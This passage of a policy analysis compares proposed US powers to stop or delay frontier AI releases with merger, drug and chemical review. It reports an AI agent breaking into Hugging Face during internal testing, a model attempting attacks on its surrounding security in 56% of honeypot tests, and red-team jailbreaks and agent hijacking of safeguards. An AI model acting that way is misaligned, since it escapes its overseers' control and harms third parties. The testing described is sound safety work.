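Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. As in California, these summaries would be a poor way to warn the regulator about a particular launch. In the invented case, the failing safeguards are discovered on 20 March, but a summary covering the first quarter would be ready on 1 April at the earliest. The summaries also concern internal use, and a model that is safe enough for a few hundred engineers can still be dangerous when released to the public.

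The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would be shorter, at 72 hours, and would apply to every frontier developer. These incidents include loss of control over a model, any unauthorised access to its weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, whether or not anyone is hurt. The bill covers more cases of access to weights than New York's amended act does. But a failed safeguard test doesn't count as an incident, so the results of 20 March wouldn't trigger a report.

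The best source of warning would be the independent verification organisations, private assessors licensed by the Under Secretary. The largest developers would have to hire one to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate, including for internal use. The verifier would report at least every six months. If new capabilities or other new information made an earlier favourable finding wrong, it would have to send a further report within seven days. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

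The referral rule has become stronger since the sponsors' first draft in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a version in which verifiers had to refer such cases to the attorney general, who could seek civil penalties. The July bill sends these referrals to the official who can stop the model.

If a verifier saw the test results on 20 March and reached its conclusion on 23 March, the referral would arrive by 26 March, leaving six days before launch, which is enough time for a provisional order.

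This depends on the verifier seeing the results. The bill entitles it to "timely access upon request", while *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes access "at any time". Under the bill's wording, a verifier that doesn't know about a test might not ask for the results. Nothing requires the verifier to examine each new model before release, or the developer to tell it the launch date. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, but would need to know a launch was coming to order one beforehand. The Under Secretary could probably fix much of this by requiring verifiers, in the rules on minimum requirements for assessments, to report on every new model before deployment.

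Many developers wouldn't have a verifier, because the requirement applies only to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A company with $1 billion a year in revenue could train a model far above the compute threshold without a verifier. It would need a yearly audit, but only of whether it had followed its own framework. The emergency power covers developers of every size, so Commerce would have the least information about the smaller ones.

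The duty would also start late. If Congress passed the bill on the last day of 2026 and the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the first licence would come no earlier than mid-2027. Developers would then have another year to hire a verifier, until at least the summer of 2028. Section 8 has no such delay, so for the first eighteen months the Secretary could stop models but would depend heavily on voluntary testing and tips.

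An employee might be the quickest source of a tip in that period. The bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, but unlike the June draft, it has no section protecting whistleblowers. Obernolte has a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has been in committee since May 2025.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent. This is a fair criticism. A verifier can recommend a fix months before a launch, and the developer must say how it will respond, but the bill doesn't require the developer to accept the recommendation. If the developer refuses, the verifier can report this in a signed opinion that goes to the Under Secretary.

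The bill also contains a milder tool, though its sponsors don't present it as a way to stop a release. The bill would require large developers to comply with their own frameworks and let the attorney general seek an injunction if they don't. If a company's framework forbids release until the safeguards pass, a judge could order the company to comply without proof that a catastrophe was imminent. The state acts have no express equivalent. The bill would also let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should make it harder for companies to write empty ones.

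### Who should give the order?

The draft that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would instead require the Commerce Department to go to a federal judge before blocking a release. The developer could release the model until the judge ruled.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since it lost two models to a letter from the Commerce Department, but the public has an interest in it too. The President can fire a Secretary, who might therefore go easy on a company close to the White House or find an imminent risk at a company that had offended it. A judge with a lifetime appointment is much harder to pressure. The FRONTIER Act's main protection against favouritism is court review of final orders, which could come six weeks after the damage was done.

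Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. The usual objection that courts are too slow is therefore weaker than it looks. Evidence is a more serious difficulty, because Commerce would need to convince a judge with no technical training, perhaps over a weekend, with a verifier's referral and a few test results. Some judges would refuse, so doubtful cases would lead to a release more often under Anthropic's draft than under the FRONTIER Act, which would temporarily stop the release in such cases.

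For open weights, the FRONTIER Act's order of events is better, because a mistaken delay lasts only weeks, while a mistaken release can't be undone. For a model behind an API, involving a judge from the start seems worth the small loss of speed. The two approaches could also be combined by letting the Secretary stop a release for a few days and requiring a judge's approval to extend the stop.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

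Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a second stop-order bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Under their bill, the Department of Homeland Security would decide on stop orders after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

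According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop or shut down their systems. They would have to report certain incidents to the department within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure. The article mentions no expiry date or hearing. Unless the bill provides its own way to challenge an order in court, a company would have to rely on the general law on challenging federal agencies.

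The bill's duty to keep a working off switch is useful, and the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. But the bill would do almost nothing to stop a new release, because it covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model that has not yet been sold would not meet the revenue threshold unless the "system" is the whole product, such as a chatbot that runs on a succession of models. The department might argue for that reading, but a company would contest it.

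Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. The bill might not have applied to that breach, because it covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

### Two bills that would hold back every covered release

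A stop order works only if an official notices the danger in time. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced on 10 November 2026, would set aside time to check for it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension. It would test whether the model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

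The developer couldn't release the model during the evaluation. Afterwards, it would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, so the bill combines a waiting period with something close to prior approval. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, so an understaffed NSA would let models through unreviewed but couldn't delay them past the deadline.

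In the invented case, the company could meet the basic 30-day requirement by handing over the model by 2 March. With the extension, it couldn't release the model before 2 April, even if it gave the model to the NSA on 1 February, the day training ended. If the NSA found the failing safeguards in March, the company would have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launch, even if no one could show that a catastrophe was imminent.

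Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is a good argument for involving the NSA in cyber tests, but it is less convincing for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, which isn't among the bill's subjects or the agency's specialities.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Developers that refused would be barred from deploying their models, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. The ban would apply only to developers that refused to take part, so a developer that cooperated could still release its model after bad test results.

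| | Who decides? | On what ground? | Must the developer wait before a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, near-term catastrophic risk | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A reported incident | No |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Results of a review before release | Yes, 30 or 60 days |

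### What would happen to the state laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the frontier acts in California, New York and Illinois. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to federalise all three. A state could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts aren't "new" obligations.

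Developers would lose little freedom from this, since the federal duties resemble the state ones. The states would lose more, because they couldn't add to the federal duties, though they could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. New York, for example, couldn't demand the transparency report thirty days before release.

A state ban on dangerous releases, like those California and New York dropped, might survive because it doesn't impose a duty to disclose, undergo an audit or report an incident, and the clause that makes section 8 exclusive binds only federal officials. A waiting period alone might survive for the same reasons, although developers would argue that it conflicts with a federal law that allows release on the day of the report. A state licence would be less likely to survive, because the section on audits also covers any "approval as a condition of"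 release.

Opposition to overriding state law began before the bill was introduced. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, rejected any attempt to "tie the hands of states", and that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake". Both were responding to the June draft, which went further than the bill in some respects.

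The technology industry wants one national rulebook for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Because the estimate covers state AI laws in general, it is very weak evidence of the cost of three similar statutes that apply to a handful of developers.

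On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, in which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stand. A state could then add a waiting period with much less legal risk. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That seems easy to judge for a longer wait, but harder for a state law that combines a shorter reporting deadline with a weaker penalty.

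### Prospects in December 2026

The emergency power has attracted less public argument than the clause on state law. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a Policy Gradients piece from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the power a "unique provision". The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who is usually very pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, called the bill a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The Times columnist expected neither safety advocates nor big technology companies to be entirely happy with the bill.

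None of these bills had become law by early December. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, as part of a larger package. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan, also a sponsor, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. She hadn't released the new text, so it isn't known whether section 8 would change.

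Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be well placed to do so, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. He has also said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, which rules out the FRONTIER Act as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it.

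The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will need Republican votes, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto what passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain. A stop order is probably easier to pass than a mandatory review, because it places no burden on a developer until the government uses it.

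## Waiting periods and prior approval where they already exist

The American AI Security Act would make developers wait 30 days before release and let them go ahead if the government missed its deadline. American companies already face similar rules when they merge or test a new drug on people, and until 2016 the rule for new chemicals worked the same way. Regulators have applied such rules for decades, so there is decent evidence of how often they intervene and how long companies really wait.

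### Mergers

Before 1976, companies often completed mergers before the two federal antitrust agencies, the FTC and DOJ, had properly examined them. Even when the government later won in court, judges were often unwilling to split the business up again. Congress created a waiting period so that the agencies could review deals while it was still possible to stop them, according to their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The problem is worse for open weights, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them, whereas a court can at least try to break up a merged company.

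Deals generally need a filing if their value meets a minimum, which rose to $126.4 million in February 2025, though some larger deals are exempt. Once both companies have filed, they must normally wait 30 days before closing the deal, or 15 days for a bankruptcy sale or a cash offer to shareholders. Unlike the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, this wait is binding, and companies that close early can be fined up to $53,088 a day.

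If the agencies do nothing, the companies can close the deal when the waiting period ends. They don't get formal clearance, though, and under the merger provisions of the U.S. Code, an agency can still sue over the deal later. To stop a deal from closing, the agencies have to go to court and argue that it may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

An agency that needs more information can issue a "second request" for documents before the first 30 days end. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they substantially comply, and only a federal court can extend the wait beyond that. Suppose the company in the invented case files on 2 March and the regulator asks for test records on 31 March. If the company needs until 20 April to produce them, it can't launch until the wait ends on 20 May, seven weeks late. A company that had its records ready would lose less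 time.

Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal year 2025. The agencies issued 41 second requests, or 2.1% of the deals where they could issue one. That share has stayed between 1.6% and 3% over the past ten years. The agencies took enforcement action against 18 deals, including two that the companies hadn't reported under the act. Some of the 18 never reached a judge because the companies dropped or restructured the deal.

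For those few deals, the wait is much longer than the statutory period. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* puts the average at 9.8 months for significant investigations of deals announced in 2025, though only twelve of those investigations had finished. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) likewise finds an average below 10 months in the first half of 2026, more than two months shorter than in the past. Companies take a long time to produce the documents, and many also sign timing agreements, in which they promise to delay closing beyond the period the law requires, because they would rather wait than be sued. According to Morrison & Foerster, the Justice Department's new model agreement still contains such a promise but offers a shorter route to companies that first hand over documents on the decisive issues.

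The agencies can also end the wait early, but companies can't rely on it. The agencies granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests for early termination in fiscal year 2016, none of 780 in 2023, and 265 of 911 in 2025. The statute allowed early termination throughout, so the difference came from the agencies' policy.

Under merger law, a buyer can't start running the target's business during the waiting period. Two oil companies, XCL and Verdun, took over significant parts of a third company's daily operations before their deal closed, and the three agreed to pay $5.6 million. A waiting period for AI models would need a similar rule for early-access partners, or a developer could serve its biggest customers before the period ended.

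The content of the filing also matters, because officials who get too little information have to either ask for more or let the deal through. In February 2025 the agencies began using a longer form, designed to let them spot problem deals within the first 30 days. A federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, and the case is on appeal. The agencies think the old form, which is nearly 50 years old, gives them too little information about modern mergers.

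### First trials of a drug in humans

A company that wants to test an experimental drug on people in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application. Although it is called an application, it works as a notice, because the trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the agency agrees, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Trials without informed consent, such as emergency treatment of unconscious patients, cannot begin without the FDA's written authorisation, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

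The FDA can issue a "clinical hold", an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way, without a judge's approval. It can impose a hold on a first-stage trial if participants would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the investigators aren't qualified or are given misleading information, or if the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks.

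This last ground gives the FDA much of its power. Officials don't have to show that the drug is dangerous, only that the company hasn't supplied the information required to judge whether it is. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. The Secretary of Commerce would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer that had tested its model badly would be harder to stop than one whose thorough tests had found a problem.

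Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA tries to settle the matter with the company before imposing a hold. It can impose the hold by telephone and send its written reasons up to 30 days later. When the company submits a complete response, the FDA has 30 days to answer, but the trial stays on hold if the agency misses that deadline. Before a hold, by contrast, the trial can begin if the FDA doesn't respond.

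In the invented case, this rule would let a regulator stop the launch by telephoning the company on 31 March. If the company sent a full account of its repaired safeguards on 15 April, the regulator would have to answer by 15 May. If the regulator missed that deadline, the model would stay off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days.

Companies objected to this arrangement when the FDA wrote the rules. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* describes a proposal that most holds should take effect only after the company had used up its appeals. The FDA defended its procedures by noting that the 30-day limit gives reviewers little time to decide. That seems right, because an agency that must decide quickly needs orders that take effect immediately. Otherwise, companies could begin their trials while the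 appeals dragged on.

FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* counts 1,960 new applications in 2025. The best figures on holds are older. In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre put 125 of 1,410 new applications (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days, most often because of manufacturing questions. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* reports 380 holds in total in fiscal year 2022, the most in twelve years. This is a count of holds, not a share of new applications, so comparing it with the 125 from 2013 doesn't show that the FDA became three times as strict.

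The 30 days are a small part of the time it takes to start a trial. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan from the FDA's parent department to speed up early research, says an average of 380 days pass between a company's request for a meeting about its application and its filing. After that, ethics review and contracts with hospitals can take up to another 13 months. The department wants to attract trials back from China and Australia, so it has a reason to stress the delays, but it also blames the FDA for some of them. The agency hadn't clearly explained what data it needed, so companies spent months on unnecessary studies to be safe.

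A new FDA pilot will let some companies submit their applications in parts. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation Trialblazer* (2026) explains that reviewers can start reading early, but the 30-day clock starts only when every part has arrived. The same approach could suit AI well, because a developer could describe its security and planned tests while the model is still training and send the final results later.

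### New chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a chemical that isn't on the agency's inventory. The EPA can extend the review by up to 90 days for good cause. Under the original act, a company could start production if the review period ended and the agency had not acted.

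In 2016 Congress kept the 90-day period but required the EPA to make a decision on every new chemical before the company could start production. If the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, production can begin. If the chemical may present such a risk, or the agency lacks the information to tell, the agency must issue an order that restricts or forbids production. If the EPA misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting.

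In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within the 90-day deadline since the change. Companies often agree to suspend the deadline, because the EPA may well impose restrictions if it has to decide on an incomplete file.

Congress turned a waiting period into prior approval by changing one clause. Chemical makers fairly complain about the queue, and environmental groups can fairly reply that under the old rule many of the same chemicals would have gone into production without a finding on their safety.

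### Approval to sell a drug

In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. It killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI regulation, recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. But a drug could still go on the market if the FDA didn't object within 60 days.

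The weakness of that rule became clear in 1960, when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The company was still seeking approval when reports of the birth defects arrived from Europe. Sixty days was too short to get the evidence Kelsey needed, so she kept the drug off the American market by using the completeness rule to extend the deadline.

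*Certified Safe* notes that thalidomide still caused 17 abnormal births in the United States. The company had given samples to doctors for loosely controlled testing, which the law on sales barely regulated. Current AI laws have a similar gap for early-access programmes.

In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review a new drug application, required proof that the drug works, and barred its sale until the agency approved it. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA now aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months for priority drugs. If it misses the target, the drug still can't be sold without approval. Of the applications filed in fiscal year 2024, the FDA approved 76% of the priority ones and 68% of the standard ones in the first round of review, according to its preliminary figures. OncoDaily's *FDA CDER Releases 15th Annual New Drug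 Therapy Approvals Report for 2025* counts 19 letters in 2025 declining to approve applications, in their existing form, for 18 novel drugs.

The FDA therefore initially rejects applications to sell a drug much more often than it puts a new trial on hold. A company can start a small trial by showing that the risks are acceptable, but to sell the drug it has to prove a benefit with years of results from patients. Prior approval works for drugs partly because the earlier trials produce the evidence the FDA needs to decide.

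### China's filing system and India's advisory

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 covers services for the public that can influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government.

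The text doesn't clearly require providers to get a licence. It refers to older rules on algorithms, which let a provider file up to ten working days after launching a service and give officials 30 working days to process a complete file. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China has run a separate filing process for generative models and expected providers to complete it before they open a service to the public. A provider submits its documents and test results to the administration's provincial office, which can test the service itself before the national office makes the final decision. A provider that hears nothing has to keep waiting, so the system works as prior approval.

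Lawyers who handle these filings commonly say the process takes several months, but the administration doesn't publish average times or refusal rates. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, among the first to get through. Many Chinese models have still reached the public. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them that year. Companies that built a product on somebody else's filed model could use a simpler local registration.

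Under a technical standard from February 2024, providers were to check that their model refused at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should. The tests mostly concern prohibited content, including political content, along with discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model could pass them and still be very good at hacking. The Measures also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering a service to the public in China, so they don't cover internal use, which the American state laws also largely leave out. Similar content tests in the United States would be subject to constitutional limits on licensing speech.

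India briefly tried a much cruder form of prior approval. In an advisory on 1 March 2024, its technology ministry told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. This followed a public dispute over Google Gemini's answer to a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The advisory named no tests, application procedure or deadline, and it was doubtful whether an advisory could impose such a duty.

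Start-ups and investors protested. Within days a minister explained that the requirement was meant for large platforms, not start-ups, although the advisory had not included that distinction. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and asking platforms to label unreliable models instead. Two weeks is too short to show anything about how approval would affect safety, but the reversal shows how quickly support can disappear when a government demands permission before it has worked out how to grant it.

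| | Formal time | If the regulator is silent | How often it intervenes or overruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers | 30 days, then 30 more after a second request is answered | Deal may close | Second requests for 2.1% of deals in fiscal 2025 |
| First drug trials | 30 days | Trial may begin, unless already on hold | Holds on 8.9% of new applications in fiscal 2013 |
| New chemicals since 2016 | 90 days, plus up to 90 | Production stays unlawful | Typically under 10% of reviews on time, as of 2023 |
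| US drug sales | Target of 6 or 10 months | Sale stays unlawful | 24% of priority and 32% of standard applications not approved in the first round |
| Chinese AI services | No fixed limit in practice | Provider waits | No published rate |

### Early proposals to license frontier models

Researchers discussed prior approval for AI well before the current bills. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although the paper says that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

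For enforcement, the paper considered both a regulator that punishes violations and a licence to deploy, and potentially to develop, frontier models. A developer would test for dangerous abilities and let outside experts examine the model. The results would determine whether it could release the model freely, with safeguards, or not at all. The paper proposed no fixed waiting period, and it warned against stifling innovation and against moving too slowly. The later state laws adopted much of the proposed reporting but did not require a licence.

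*Certified Safe* went into far more detail a year later. It took its design from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies each new type of aircraft, and applied it to models above a large compute threshold. A developer would have to pass three stages:

- Before training, the regulator would authorise the run after checking the developer's security and its estimate of what the model would be able to do.
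- During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one.
- After training, the developer would carry out the experiments. If the regulator accepted the results, it would issue a "deployment card" with the conditions for release and for safety afterwards.

In the hypothetical case, the company would have needed its first approval in autumn 2026, before the training run began. Requiring approval for a model that doesn't exist yet is a large intrusion on the company, but it also addresses theft and dangerous internal use. *Certified Safe* still lists unauthorised internal use among its main enforcement problems, since a developer that already has the model can use it without telling anyone.

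*Certified Safe* reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. But engineers know what an aircraft has to withstand, and they learned much of it from crashes. The proposal acknowledged that nobody yet had a full list of requirements for a safe AI model, or reliable experiments to prove that a model met them, and it called for urgent work on both. When it was published, no existing model had reached the compute threshold in the federal reporting order then in force, so there seemed to be some time to do that work.

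### What carries over to AI

Some of these rules would transfer easily to frontier AI models. The waiting period should start only when the developer's file is complete, and a request for missing results should extend it. Otherwise, a developer could submit a vague report and wait out the 30 days. The law should also state what happens if the regulator doesn't respond, both before and after it has objected, since the FDA's rules show that the two answers can sensibly differ.

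Merger review's low rate of intervention would not carry over to frontier AI models. Merger officials can let about 98% of deals through without a second request because most are plainly harmless. If developers release six frontier models every three months, as Neil Chilson described, a regulator would receive about 24 filings a year. At the merger rate of 2.1%, it would conduct one in-depth review every two years. With so few models, each among the most capable in the world, a regulator could reasonably examine every one closely. The typical wait would then be closer to that of a merger that receives a second request than to that of one that doesn't.

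An AI model is much less stable than a merger agreement, which identifies the companies and the terms, or a drug, which will be the same substance in five years. A model's developer can train it further, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards, and users can discover abilities that testing missed. The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline, for example, surfaced after the government had helped test the model's safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information emerged after release.

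This makes it hard to decide when a new wait should begin. If every change started one, Anthropic would have had to wait 30 days before installing the classifier that blocked the jailbreak. But a developer could exploit a rule that ignored all changes by filing for a modest model and making it much more capable after the wait. A sensible rule would exempt changes that only add protection and require a new filing for those that add dangerous abilities, but the developer would usually be the first to judge which kind of change it was making.

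A bigger obstacle is that frontier AI has no agreed tests yet. "Substantially lessen competition" is vague too, but judges have applied it for decades, and economists have standard ways of measuring market concentration. Toxicologists can estimate a safe first dose from animal studies. Without similar measures for AI, the FDA's most useful power would be especially hard to copy. A regulator that could hold back any model without "sufficient information" about its risks could hold back all of them, because no developer can yet supply that information. To keep this power from becoming a general ban, a statute would have to list the tests required for a complete file and be updated as the science improved.

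Drug regulators also learn from small trials before they allow wide use. The closest equivalent in AI is a limited release, like OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies. A limited release can reveal ordinary faults and give defenders a head start. But it is a poor test of misuse, because the approved companies are unlikely to include anyone who wants to build a weapon, whereas patients in a drug trial have broadly the same biology as those who later take the drug.

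## What a mandatory wait could achieve

Merger review and the American AI Security Act both start with a 30-day wait, but a wait is only worth having if someone can put it to use. The argument for imposing one on frontier models has four premises:

1. Developers can't undo some releases.
2. Outsiders can learn something during the wait that changes whether or how a developer releases the model.
3. Other people can use the time to prepare.
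4. Developers won't wait long enough unless the law makes them.

A mandatory wait does some good if either testing or preparation works, provided that the developer wouldn't have waited anyway. Testing and preparation are more valuable because a release can't be reversed. But irreversibility alone doesn't make a wait useful, because if nobody tests or prepares anything, the same model comes out a month later.

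In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave similar reasons for regulating frontier models. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models can spread quickly. They also expected self-regulation to be insufficient.

### Releases that developers can't undo

This premise is clearly true of open weights but mostly false of models behind an API. Anthropic, for example, switched off Fable 5 within hours in June. A developer that hosts its model can also repair it for every user at once. A developer that has published weights can only offer a corrected copy, and people who want the flaw will keep using the old one.

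Some developers try to build protection into the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied this method in open-weight protein models. It reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective but might not last through fine-tuning, the further training that anyone with the weights can do.

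A developer can stop harm from growing by switching off the API, but that doesn't undo everything. An attacker who had access for one weekend keeps the attack code written in that time, and a victim's stolen data stays stolen.

A better objection is that open models usually trail the best closed ones, so releasing them adds less danger than it seems to. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Attackers may therefore have had similar abilities for months before an open model arrives, though from hosted models with safeguards and account bans. The objection weakens as the gap narrows, and it doesn't apply to an open model at the frontier.

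Suppose that two equally capable frontier models, one hosted and one with open weights, have the same serious flaw. Testers would find it during a 30-day wait. Without the wait, someone would report it 30 days after launch, when the developer could still fix the hosted model but couldn't recall the open weights. The wait therefore prevents 30 days of misuse of the hosted model, and prevents misuse of the open one until other open models catch up, which takes four to seven months on AISI's figures. If misuse is spread evenly over time and the developer acts on what the testers find, the wait prevents roughly four to seven times as much misuse of the open model.

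### What outside testers have found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes such testing in unusual detail. In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards that stop OpenAI's products from helping with biological weapons. The work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week.

OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so they might have needed much longer to find what AISI could find in weeks.

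AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed the products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which get around the safeguards for a range of forbidden requests, but these required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

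The account is good evidence that outsiders can improve a model before its release, even though OpenAI wrote it. It is weaker evidence for a fixed wait, because the work lasted about three months and overlapped with development, and OpenAI concluded that continuing collaboration yields more than one-off tests before deployment. That conclusion would suit a company that dislikes deadlines, but testing that starts only when the model is finished does leave little time for repairs.

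The American counterpart, CAISI, which tests models under voluntary agreements, had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The attack, which worked about half the time, could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A wait might have brought this discovery forward, but the gain would have been small for a hosted product that could be fixed so quickly.

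AISI often publishes its results after a model is already on the market:

| Model tested | Public release | AISI's published findings |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024, 28 days after |
| OpenAI o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024, 13 days after |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 26 November 2025, 2 days after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Never released to the public | 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced it |
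| GPT-6 Astra (simulated attacks) | From 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026, 25 days after |

Tests may influence developers even when the results are published late, because developers may see them well before the public does. But customers and other governments usually can't use the results before launch. Mythos Preview was the exception. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and security experts widely cited its findings while the model was still restricted.

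The tests of GPT-6 Astra are the best example of why a second opinion matters. Two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra the company's most aligned model, meaning that it most reliably did what people intended. OpenAI had set up "honeypots", tests that tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

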